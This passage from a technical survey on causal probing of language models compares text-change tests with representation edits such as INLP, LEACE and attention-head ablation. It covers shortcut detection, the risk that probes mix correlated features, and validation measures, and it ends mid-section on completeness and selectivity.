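Davies and colleagues could not check the results of their edits because they had no independent measure of how much BERT depends on each word relation. Changing the input text can provide such a check. If an experimenter changes only one detail of a question, any change in the model's output is an effect of that detail, however the model processes it internally. In some tasks, logic or physics also determines the correct answer after the change. Text changes are therefore useful for finding shortcuts, which are spurious features that a model relies on because they often occur with the correct answer.

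### Removing and keeping features in logical inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used a restricted version in which the two sentences differ in a single noun phrase. Two features then determine the answer. One is whether the new phrase is more general than the old one, more specific, or unrelated. The other is the monotonicity of the context. In an upward context, a more general phrase keeps the sentence true, so if Ann bought a poodle, she bought a dog. Negation creates a downward context, where a more specific phrase keeps the sentence true, so if Ann did not buy a dog, she did not buy a poodle.

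| Context | New phrase more general | New phrase more specific | New phrase unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Downward | Does not follow | Follows | Does not follow |

A model that ignored either feature could get at most four of these six cases right, or 67% if all six are equally common. The two best models that Rozanova and colleagues tested, both versions of RoBERTa-large with extra training, scored about 80%, which is fairly good evidence that they use both features.

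Amnesic probing gave the opposite result. Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the final-layer vector that the model's classifier uses to choose its answer. In the table, model A is roberta-large-mnli-help and model B is roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning. Probe accuracies are in percentages, and changes in NLI accuracy are in percentage points.

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy, A | Change in NLI accuracy, A | Probe accuracy, B | Change in NLI accuracy, B |
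|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.58 → 40.23 | +0.06 | 62.70 → 26.21 | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | 87.65 → 41.43 | −0.09 | 89.79 → 46.51 | 0.00 |
| Both, as one combined label | 64.48 → 20.53 | +0.32 | 57.64 → 8.08 | −1.67 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.05 → 40.56 | −1.57 | 82.80 → 57.86 | −16.53 |

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that an unchanged score after INLP does not show that a feature is unused. If it did, these figures would mean that neither model uses the features that determine the answer, and that model A hardly needs information about the answer to give it.

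They suspect that INLP removed too little. Features with only two or three values take up few directions in a very large vector, and the rest of the vector may hold the same information. Removing a few random directions also had no effect, so the usual control was uninformative. The small number of directions is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lowered BERT's word prediction by 7 points by removing only 12 directions.

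The removal may also have left nonlinear traces. Rozanova and colleagues set this possibility aside because they take the model's final classification layer to be linear. But a linear classifier is itself a linear probe, so if the removal worked, it should do poorly too. Model A's classifier still got 78% of answers right from vectors in which the trained probe found the answer only 41% of the time. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a small nonlinear layer before its output, which could use information the probes missed. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned, from much more data, a linear direction that the probes failed to find.

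Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the edit. Where amnesic probing removes the directions that INLP found, mnestic probing removes everything else:

h' = (I − P)h

Here P is INLP's projection matrix. For the toy vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), mnestic probing keeps (1.2, 1.6), the part that INLP subtracts. INLP finds its directions in rounds, so Rozanova and colleagues could restore them gradually and measure NLI accuracy after each round.

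The first directions for the correct answer and for the combined label raised accuracy sharply, and those for the relation between the phrases raised it almost as sharply. The monotonicity directions did not raise it much faster than random directions did, so the experiment gives little evidence that the classifier uses them.

Amnesic probing tests whether the model needs the probed directions, and mnestic probing tests whether they are enough. Both results can be correct if the vector encodes the answer in more than one way, because the classifier can then use either encoding. Mnestic probing also has a weak control, because accuracy tends to rise when any directions are restored. In some runs, restoring as few as three random directions brought back the model's original accuracy. Rozanova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each result with many random selections of directions.

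### Structural counterfactuals in LIBERTy

Outside logic, few tasks have a rule for how a model's output should change when one feature of a text changes. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) solved this by generating the texts from causal models they specified in full. They built three datasets, in which a language model has to diagnose an illness from a forum post, rate a job applicant from a personal statement, or predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

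For the medical posts, the causal model first draws an illness (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) and then seven symptoms that depend on it, such as fever and dizziness. GPT-4o turns the symptoms into a post of about 310 words, guided by an invented persona and a template based on a real Reddit post. To find out how a diagnosis depends on fever, Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals:

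1. Keep the persona, the template and all the random draws behind the original post.
2. Change fever from present to absent.
3. Recompute everything that depends on fever, and have GPT-4o write the post again with no randomness in its choice of words.

The result is a structural counterfactual, and it supplies a reference effect:

effect = f(x') − f(x)

where x is the original post, x' is the new one, and f gives the model's probability for each illness. Unlike a representation edit, this comparison uses two texts that the model can process normally. But GPT-4o might also change incidental wording when it rewrites the post, and the reference effect would include the consequences.

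The reference effect can include the effects of several features, because changing one feature can alter others. In one interview from the workplace dataset, changing the nurse from male to female also moved her from the psychiatric department to intensive care. The difference in the model's prediction therefore includes the effect of the department. Editing only the model's encoding of gender would leave the department unchanged, so the two tests could disagree even if both worked perfectly.

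Toker and colleagues compared the reference effects with estimates from several explanation methods, including LEACE. They used LEACE only on the medical posts, because a symptom can be absent. The other datasets involve changes such as from one gender to another, and they consider removal ill-defined for such changes. To estimate each symptom's effect, they erased the symptom from the average of the model's token vectors and measured how the prediction changed.

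The table compares LEACE with three other methods. Two are matching methods, which search for existing posts that have the desired symptom value and otherwise resemble the original. One measures similarity using the representations of a classifier trained on the same diagnosis task, and the other uses predicted symptoms and illness. In the third method, rewriting, Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the original post. The first number in each cell is the distance from the reference effect (0 is perfect). The second is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies the larger of two effects (1 is perfect).

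| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by task representations | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.73 |
| Matching by predicted features | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.67 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.46 |
| LEACE | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.41 |

If ties are rare, random guessing would identify the larger effect about half the time, and LEACE did no better. LEACE was better at ranking symptoms by their average effect over the whole dataset, ordering 62% of pairs correctly, averaged over the three models, compared with 86% for matching by task representations and 43% for rewriting. For DeBERTa, it identified two of the three most influential symptoms.

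LEACE's errors may be partly because it moves posts with and without a symptom towards a common average, rather than making the symptom absent. For example, if half the posts mention fever, the average post with fever moves only halfway towards the average post without it. This would make the estimated effects too small, but if they all shrank equally, their order would stay the same.

Correlations between symptoms more likely caused the wrong order. Influenza usually brings both fever and weakness, so posts that mention fever also mention weakness more often. LEACE can make the two groups' averages equal only by also changing how the model encodes weakness, whereas the structural counterfactual changes fever while the illness stays the same. Removing all linear information about one feature therefore cannot leave every correlated feature intact, even when the method estimates the averages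 exactly.

The poor results for rewriting show that changing the text is not always a reliable test either. In earlier work on restaurant reviews, where people wrote the reference texts, rewriting by language models did better than matching. Toker and colleagues argue that it did well there because people and language models make similar edits, not because those edits capture causal effects. However, their own comparison may favour matching, because GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the posts available for matching, while Gemini's edits may differ in style. The best matching method also used a DeBERTa classifier, which may help explain why it was most accurate on DeBERTa.

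### Irrelevant numbers in physics questions

Physics questions allow a much smaller change to the text, because replacing one irrelevant number doesn't change the correct answer. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 sets of four questions that differ only in such a number. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also gives the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². For each set, a symbolic algebra program confirmed that the irrelevant number cannot affect the answer.

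They measured how much the detail lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer y*:

S = max over j of [log p(y* | x₀) − log p(y* | xⱼ)]

Here x₀ is the first version of the question and xⱼ is one of the other three. A solver that ignored the detail would have S = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all four versions of the floor-area question correctly, but when the area went from 10 to 80 m², its log-probability for the answer fell by 1.03, which means the probability fell by about 64%.

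Mishra and colleagues call a model sensitive to a set if S is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a fall of about 39%. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32, with only 25 in common. Qwen was sensitive to 34% of the sets in which the detail was an irrelevant quantity, such as a wall temperature, and 53% of those in which it had the same units as the answer. It was also sensitive to all five sets that restated the given quantity in other units, such as 0.2 kW for 200 W, but these are not evidence of a shortcut because the model needs the restated number to answer.

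The largest effects can be misleading. In one question the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 N·m gave S = 10.03. But Qwen got all four versions wrong, and its probability for the correct answer was already about 10⁻²⁰ before the change. S is a ratio of probabilities, so it can be very large even when both probabilities are tiny. The unrelated torque clearly affects the computation, but its effect on such an improbable answer matters less in practice than the smaller effect in the floor-area question.

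Mishra and colleagues next trained a linear probe on Qwen's layer 18 to predict, from the last token of the question, which sets Qwen would be sensitive to. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.760 over the four versions, compared with 0.727 for a simpler predictor based on the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities, a difference well within the margin of error. When they held out whole areas of physics, such as mechanics, the probe's score was indistinguishable from results with shuffled labels. The probe is therefore only modest evidence for an internal state specific to shortcuts. It may partly detect difficult questions or familiar templates.

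This probe also differs from those in the earlier experiments in that it predicts the model's behaviour rather than a feature of the text. A probe trained to predict which version of the detail a question contained scored 0.532, close to chance. The numbers differ from set to set, so this score does not show that Qwen fails to encode them, but the probe provided no usable direction for removing the detail.

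The main intervention did not use a probe's direction. Attention blocks consist of parallel units called heads, and Mishra and colleagues switched off four of them in layer 16. They tested this on 20 sets in which a distractor with the same units as the answer had a strong effect, and measured

recovery = (S before − S after) / S before

A value of 1 means the loss of confidence has disappeared. The average was 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size. One head alone gave 1.85. Accuracy on 40 other sets barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

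However, a recovery of 1.87 is too large for a clean removal. It would turn a loss of 2 in log-probability into a gain of 1.74, so the irrelevant number would still affect Qwen's confidence, but in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues also report an average of 0.97 with each set capped at 1, but capping excludes this overshoot from the average. The result is good evidence that the heads carry the distractor's influence, but not that switching them off makes Qwen ignore it. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a reasoning model from DeepSeek at the places tested.

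In a separate test, adding the probe's direction to Qwen's representations for questions with stable confidence raised S steadily, but even at twice the probe's own scale, only 37% of the sets became sensitive. The direction therefore accounts for only part of the behaviour.

### Rewriting inputs to remove a shortcut

Ordinary text seldom contains a single number that one can replace without consequences. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts and the rewriting of natural sentences. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset whose labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Earlier research had found that models trained on it use word overlap between the sentences as a sign of entailment and negation as a sign of contradiction. UNMASK received neither pattern in advance. It works in four steps:

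1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
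4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The program runs the expression again to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The final measure is the change in the classifier's probability for the label y that usually accompanies the pattern:

Δp = p(y | rewritten text) − p(y | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if the average Δp is below −0.03 and statistically significant, even if the predicted label does not change.

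Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The three that passed only for BERT were associated with contradiction. The pattern that passed for neither model combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its presence multiplied the odds of contradiction by about ten in the data. A strong correlation between a pattern and a label in the training data therefore doesn't show that a model uses the pattern.

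The same procedure found no shortcuts in classifiers of film reviews, although it tested 13 patterns that predicted the label well. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right result, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. However, the test can detect reliance on a particular surface pattern, but not on the meaning that the rewrite preserves. A rewrite that preserves the label might replace "wonderful" with "superb", and a classifier that relies on positive words would give the same answer to both. The null result therefore does not show that BERT ignores sentiment words.

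### What each kind of test costs

The physics questions allow the cleanest text change, since only one number differs. In natural text, one change often requires others. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changed the gender of Spanish nouns and used each sentence's grammatical structure to find the other words that had to change. "El programador talentoso" ("the talented programmer") became "la programadora talentosa". The method works only for nouns that refer to people or animals, because the gender of a noun like "puente" ("bridge") is fixed. Some of the new sentences were also grammatical but implausible, such as one about a man who gave birth to six babies.

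UNMASK uses language models to rewrite texts, which introduces further errors. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in one text, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. The method also cannot find shortcuts such as topic or style, which do not fit into a simple true-or-false expression.

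Editing a representation doesn't require a valid new sentence, and it can show where in the network a feature matters. But it does require labelled examples and a probe that detects the intended feature. Amini and colleagues used their altered sentences to test whether probes did this. Probes predicted gender from representations of whole sentences with over 90% accuracy on the original data, but only about 60% once the data included counterparts with the gender changed. Much of the original accuracy must have come from other information correlated with gender, which an edit guided by such a probe would also change.

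### Which claims have support from both

LIBERTy compares the two kinds of test directly, but the symptoms it changes are legitimate evidence for a diagnosis, not shortcuts. Claims about spurious features require combining results from separate experiments.

| Claim | Evidence from changing the text | Evidence from editing the model's internal state |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa rely on mentions of identity groups when judging toxicity | Yes | Some, from LEACE |
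| Qwen2.5-7B's confidence depends on irrelevant quantities | Yes | Yes from attention heads, partial from a probe |
| Llama-3.1-8B's confidence depends on irrelevant quantities | Yes | No reliable effect found |
| BERT relies on word overlap and negation in NLI | Yes | Inconclusive |
| BERT and RoBERTa rely on irrelevant word relations | Not tested by Davies and colleagues | Weak, because the edits were probably not clean |

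In tests on toxicity in online comments, UNMASK found ten patterns, six of which included words for identity groups. Rewriting comments to remove the patterns lowered the probability of the associated label in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava also used LEACE to erase the patterns they had verified, then measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned. This accuracy rose from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. An improvement would be expected if the erased patterns had misled the models, but it could also occur if the edit merely shifted the balance between "toxic" and "not toxic" predictions. Ruling that out would require a control with random directions.

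Erasing word overlap with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. This does not confirm that BERT used overlap as a shortcut, because overlap correlates with entailment and erasing it completely also damages the encoding of the correct answer. HANS is a more informative test because its sentence pairs are designed so that word overlap often suggests the wrong answer. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to discount the verified patterns, its accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%. This supports the result from rewriting, but it comes from a newly trained model, not from an edit to the original one.

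## Probes that learn the wrong feature

When Ravuru and Srivastava erased word overlap from BERT, they also damaged its encoding of the correct answer, because overlap correlates with entailment. Any edit guided by a probe carries this risk, since a probe can learn to use a correlated feature along with the one it is trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can do this even when the intended feature alone would give perfect accuracy. The paper also showed that removing a feature can ruin a classifier that never used it.

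### An edit that changes two features at once

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first encodes the number of the subject, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the second encodes the number of the noun nearest the verb in the same way. An experimenter trains a probe for the subject's number on sentences in which the two nouns always agree, so the data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The linear probe that separates these points by the widest gap has the direction

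w = (1, 1)/√2

Projecting out this direction turns a vector (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). The table shows the result for all four kinds of sentence, and the result of using AlterRep with α = 1 to switch the feature instead.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Original vector | After removal | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular | Singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
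| Plural | Singular | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Singular | Plural | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Removal destroys both features in the common sentences, where the nouns agree. It removes nothing in the rare sentences where they disagree, and the subject's number can still be read from the first coordinate.

Suppose the model chooses its verb from the second coordinate alone, so it relies entirely on the nearest noun. After the removal, it can only guess in the common sentences, and its accuracy drops sharply. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the model uses the subject's number.

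The usual controls for amnesic probing would not reveal the mistake. In a space of 768 dimensions, removing a few random directions would barely change either coordinate, so it would have little effect on the model's accuracy. Giving the label back would restore accuracy in the common sentences, because the subject and the nearest noun have the same number in those sentences.

### Why a maximum-margin probe mixes features

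No training method could tell the two features apart in data where they always agree. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers a case that should be much easier for the probe. It makes these assumptions:

- The named feature and the correlated features occupy separate coordinates, and the data are centred on zero.
- The coordinates of the named feature are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
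- Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example.
- Take the best probe that uses only the named feature, and the examples nearest its boundary. For these examples, the correlated coordinates also separate the two values.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin probe always gives some weight to the correlated features, even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

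The proof starts from the clean probe and tilts it slightly. In the example, the clean probe has direction (1, 0), and its boundary lies at distance 1 from (1, 1). If one tilts the direction towards the second coordinate by an angle θ, the distance becomes

cos θ + sin θ

For a tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, this is 0.995 + 0.100 = 1.095. Relying less on the first coordinate subtracts 0.005, but the second coordinate adds 0.100. Examples further from the boundary start outside the old margin, so a small enough tilt cannot bring any of them inside it.

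Adding exceptions to the training data does not necessarily help. Suppose the data also include (3, −1) and (−3, 1), sentences in which the nouns disagree and the model encodes the subject's number three times as strongly as the other noun's. The clean probe and the mixed probe (1, 1)/√2 both classify every sentence correctly, but the clean probe has a margin of 1, while the mixed probe has a margin of 1.41 for both kinds of sentence. A maximum-margin probe will therefore weight the two nouns equally, however many such exceptions there are.

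The result changes if the exceptions are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), on the clean probe's margin. Any tilt then brings some examples closer to the boundary, so the clean probe has the largest margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a single coordinate encodes the named feature, a maximum-margin probe mixes in other coordinates only if they separate the examples at the margin.

Most probes in causal probing use logistic regression, which approaches the maximum-margin solution only after very long training on separable data. Stopping earlier can make the probe worse. If 90% of the sentences are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and 10% are exceptions at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the first training step from zero weights moves the probe in the direction (1, 0.8). Further training would gradually reduce the weight on the second coordinate, but a probe trained only briefly may keep much of it.

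Kumar and colleagues then show that if the probe uses both the named feature and the correlated one, INLP's first projection corrupts the correlated feature, and no later projection can repair it. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate becomes (b − a)/2, so a model that used to depend only on b now depends on a as well. If the probe relies entirely on the correlated feature, the projection damages that feature and leaves the named one untouched. Each further round that finds a new direction shortens the vectors, so with enough rounds INLP can destroy all the information in them.

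### Removing a feature from classifiers that do not use it

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions without the theorem's assumptions by running INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the feature it was meant to remove. Removing only that feature should have no effect on such a classifier.

In their MultiNLI experiment, the classifier predicts whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise, and the feature to remove is the presence of a negation word such as "nobody" or "never" in the hypothesis. They trained the classifier, a version of RoBERTa, only on examples without these words, so negation could not help it. They then froze it and trained INLP's probes on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees. They measured the correlation by κ, the share of examples where the two labels match, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation.

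They did the same with two sets of tweets. For synthetic text, they added up standard word vectors instead of using RoBERTa. Each synthetic sentence consists of ten number words, such as "fifteen", or ten other words, such as "balloon". To make length a correlated feature, they added the word "pad" ten times to sentences made of number words. The last column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy after about 20 rounds of INLP.

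| Data | What the classifier predicts | Feature to remove | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Whether there are number words | Sentence length | 50% at every level of correlation |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction or not | Negation word | 50%, unless κ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether the tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless κ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race, inferred from words and location | Below 60%, unless κ = 0.5 |

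Guessing would give 50%, so the edit left the MultiNLI classifier no better than chance. Someone using amnesic probing would take this loss as evidence that the classifier relied on negation. But in the control condition, which had no correlation, the same number of rounds on the same classifier did not reduce accuracy to chance. The damage on MultiNLI must therefore come mainly from the correlation in the probes' training data. On synthetic text, accuracy collapsed even at κ = 0.5, though more slowly, so correlation can't be the only cause there.

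INLP's usual stopping rule would not have prevented this, because a probe can predict negation better than chance from contradiction alone. At κ = 0.8, the contradiction label matches the negation label 80% of the time. INLP would therefore continue until the probe could no longer detect contradiction either.

Stopping INLP when the classifier's own accuracy starts to fall does not solve the problem, because partial removal can make the classifier depend more on the feature that INLP was supposed to remove, as the theorem predicts. In the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

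For natural text, where one cannot easily change the feature directly, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

Both accuracies are for the examples that go against the correlation. In MultiNLI, these are contradictions without a negation word and non-contradictions with one. If a clean classifier gets 90% of them right and the tested one 63%, the score is 0.3. The score for a probe swaps the roles of the two labels. In the early rounds on synthetic text, the probes' scores rose close to 1 even at κ = 0.5, meaning they got nearly all such examples wrong.

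The score cannot always distinguish a classifier that relies on the feature from one that is damaged. A classifier that guesses at random gets 50% of the examples right. Compared with a clean classifier that gets 90% right, it would score 0.44, even though it uses no features. On synthetic text, the score correlated well with the effect of changing the sentence length (0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise), but the classifiers in that comparison could still do their task.

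Those classifiers were trained with adversarial removal, in which the network learns its main task while also learning to make a probe for the unwanted feature fail. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, training can favour a representation that keeps the unwanted feature, because that representation gives the main task a wider margin without improving the probe's accuracy. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero, and it brought no significant improvement on either Twitter dataset.

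### Whether counterfactual edits avoid the problem

Canby and colleagues reply that this critique does not extend to causal probing in general. They argue that it concerns whether a model can be fine-tuned to use what remains after a removal, whereas causal probing tests whether a frozen model already uses the feature. This is only partly correct. Kumar and colleagues did fine-tune RoBERTa for each task, but before the removal. In their main experiments, they kept both RoBERTa and its output classifier frozen while INLP ran, and accuracy still collapsed. In an additional experiment, they retrained the classifier after each round and got similar results. They did not test a pretrained model doing a task without any fine-tuning, such as BERT choosing a verb.

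Canby and colleagues also point out that the evidence comes from removing features with linear methods, so it may not apply to nonlinear or counterfactual edits. Kumar and colleagues never switched a feature to another value, but the mixing happens when the probe is trained, before anyone chooses an edit. In the two-coordinate example, using the probe to switch the subject from plural to singular turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1). A model that reads only the nearest noun will then change its verb, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it relies on the subject. A gradient-based edit such as FGSM has the same effect, because it moves both coordinates by equal amounts. A nonlinear probe is no safer if the two features always agree in its training data.

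The direction in which the output moves can help rule out general damage, as in the relative-clause experiment, but it cannot rule out mixing, because both nouns predict the same verb in the common sentences. Only sentences in which the nouns disagree could show which noun the model relies on, and the mixed edit changes nothing in those sentences.

Measurements by Canby and colleagues suggest that counterfactual edits do affect other features. They measured selectivity, where a value of 1 would mean that an edit to the subject's grammatical number left the distracting noun's number unaffected. In BERT's last layer, switching the subject's number had a selectivity of 0.37 to 0.72, depending on the method, compared with 0.78 for removing it. Mixed probes could be part of the reason, because the two nouns' numbers correlate in the probes' training data.

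They are probably not the main reason. In the test sentences with a distracting noun, that noun is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones, a fairly weak correlation. AlterRep also uses the same probes as INLP, so the difference in selectivity must come from how the two methods use the directions. The reply therefore shows that results for INLP do not settle how well other methods work, but it gives no reason to think that those methods avoid mixing.

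### Balancing the training data

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation before training the probe, by discarding examples until the subject's number doesn't predict the other noun's. Canby and colleagues did this for their validation probes, and the MultiNLI results at κ = 0.5 suggest that it can prevent the worst damage. But it can mean discarding a lot of data. Their test set has about 50,000 sentences with a distracting noun, but both nouns are plural in only about 4,000 of them, so making all four combinations of singular and plural equally common would leave about 16,000.

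A probe can still learn an unintended feature when the labels are balanced. In the example with exceptions at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), the maximum-margin probe would weight both nouns equally even if the exceptions were as common as the other sentences. The nouns' labels would then be independent, but the strength of the subject's encoding would still depend on whether the nouns agree.

The same example shows a weakness of testing the probe on sentences where the nouns disagree. The mixed probe gets all of these right because the subject's strong encoding outweighs the nearest noun's. High accuracy on these sentences rules out a probe that uses only the nearest noun, but not one that uses both nouns. A stricter test would change only the nearest noun and check whether the probe's score changes. If the vector went from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the mixed probe's score would fall from 1.41 to 0, while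 a clean probe's would stay the same. This test requires text in which one feature can change without the other, as in the Spanish sentences of Amini and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the removal method on a classifier known not to use the feature. If the classifier gets worse or starts to use the feature, the method is unsafe for that data. Such a classifier can be hard to obtain. Researchers can train one to detect contradiction on examples without negation, but no version of BERT is known to ignore the grammatical number of nouns.

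### Reasoning type or question format

Balancing is impossible when a feature and its confounder always occur together. This was the case in an experiment by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They set out to test claims that language models have separate internal representations for different types of reasoning. Like many such studies, theirs took each type from a different benchmark, with 250 problems from each:

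- Deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, came from LogiQA 2.0.
- Induction, which generalizes from observed patterns, came from the science questions of ARC-Challenge.
- Abduction, which looks for the best explanation, came from αNLI, whose problems have two answer options instead of four.

At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels are identical. These scores don't show whether the probe detects deduction or the style of LogiQA.

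Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each representation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probes of what remained were 33.5% accurate, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

The drop does not support such a strong conclusion, because it would have happened even if Qwen encoded the type of reasoning perfectly. Subtracting whatever the source predicts gives all three groups nearly the same average. By the equal-means theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then do appreciably better than a constant guess. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this subtraction may remove genuine signal. Their experiment does show that perfect probe accuracy in this design is not evidence that the model encodes reasoning type.

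They also intervened on problems that Qwen had got wrong by adding the difference between two types' average representations at layer 32. Qwen then solved 40.0% of these problems, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). With at most 15 problems, the test could have missed a moderate effect, so it remains unclear whether Qwen uses the direction.

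### Predicting the representation from the features

Another response to correlated features is to reverse the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the model's representation from a list of features. They fit it with all the features, leave one out, fit it again, and see how much worse the prediction becomes. Their measure is the unexplained variance:

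UV = (squared prediction error) / (total variance of the representation)

The increase in UV when a feature is omitted measures what that feature contributes beyond all the others. An ordinary probe for part of speech may succeed by recognising individual words, since many words nearly always belong to one class. If an encoding probe also includes word identity, the increase in UV from omitting part of speech measures only what word identity does not explain.

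In the two-coordinate example, the numbers of both nouns together predict the representation perfectly, so UV is 0. If the nouns are independent and equally often singular and plural, leaving out the subject's number raises UV to 0.5, because half the variance becomes unpredictable. If the nouns agree in 90% of sentences, UV rises only to 0.18, because the other noun's number still predicts most of the subject's variance. If they always agree, UV stays at 0 when either noun's number is left out. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe cannot separate features that always occur together. However, leaving out either feature does not raise its UV, whereas an ordinary probe would predict both features with perfect accuracy.

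Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to the speech model wav2vec2. They found that syntactic features and word identity contribute independently to the representations. This is better evidence that the models encode syntax than probe accuracy is. But the method doesn't edit the representations, and they note that it cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

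### Confounders that nobody has listed

All of these remedies require a researcher to identify and label the correlated feature. Canby and colleagues balanced their validation data for one distracting noun, but the subject's number could also correlate with the article's topic or the sentence's length. The spuriousness score requires labels for both features, and an encoding probe controls only for the features on its list. Shen and colleagues, for example, represent word identity with standard word vectors, so any information about a word that those vectors lack could still be mistaken for syntax.

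The reasoning experiment shows how hard it is to complete such a list. When Sahoo and colleagues compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe still told them apart almost perfectly, so it must have used something other than the number of options. If they had subtracted only the features they could name, such as response length, differences in vocabulary and subject matter would have remained. Subtracting the source benchmark accounts for every difference between the datasets, including the difference in reasoning they wanted to study.

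## Measuring whether an intervention did what was intended

Carefully chosen training data make a clean edit more likely but do not guarantee one, so a researcher also has to check what each edit changed. The model's output cannot be used for this check, because if BERT still chooses "locks" after an edit to the subject's number, it may not use that encoding, or the edit may have failed to change it. Canby and colleagues therefore measure the edit separately from the output, with a second set of probes that are not used for editing.

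### The validation probes

The sentences come from a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. Of the data, 40% went to training the validation probes, another 40% to training the probes that guide the edits, and 20% to testing. Using the same probe to guide and validate the edits would make almost every edit look successful, because the edits are designed to change that probe's output. All the probes read the representation of the masked verb.

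The grammatical numbers of the two nouns are independent in the validation data. If they were correlated, the probe for "keys" might indicate damage to "keys" when only "boy" had changed. Canby and colleagues kept the overall shares of singular and plural unchanged, which discards less data than making all four combinations equally common. In data distributed like their test set, their method would keep roughly 39,000 of the 50,000 sentences with a distracting noun, while equalizing the combinations would keep 16,000.

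The validation probes tried were both linear and nonlinear. A nonlinear probe was always the most accurate on held-out sentences, so the main results use nonlinear probes, and a second analysis uses linear ones. No validation probe was trained on edited representations.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Both measures compare probability distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

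δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

For an edit meant to switch a feature, the target distribution gives the new value a probability of 1. Completeness is

C = 1 − δ(P_after, P_target)

where P_after is the validation probe's output for the edited representation. Suppose an edit should switch the subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9. The distance from the target is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so completeness is 0.9.

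For an edit meant to remove a feature with k values, the target gives every value the same probability:

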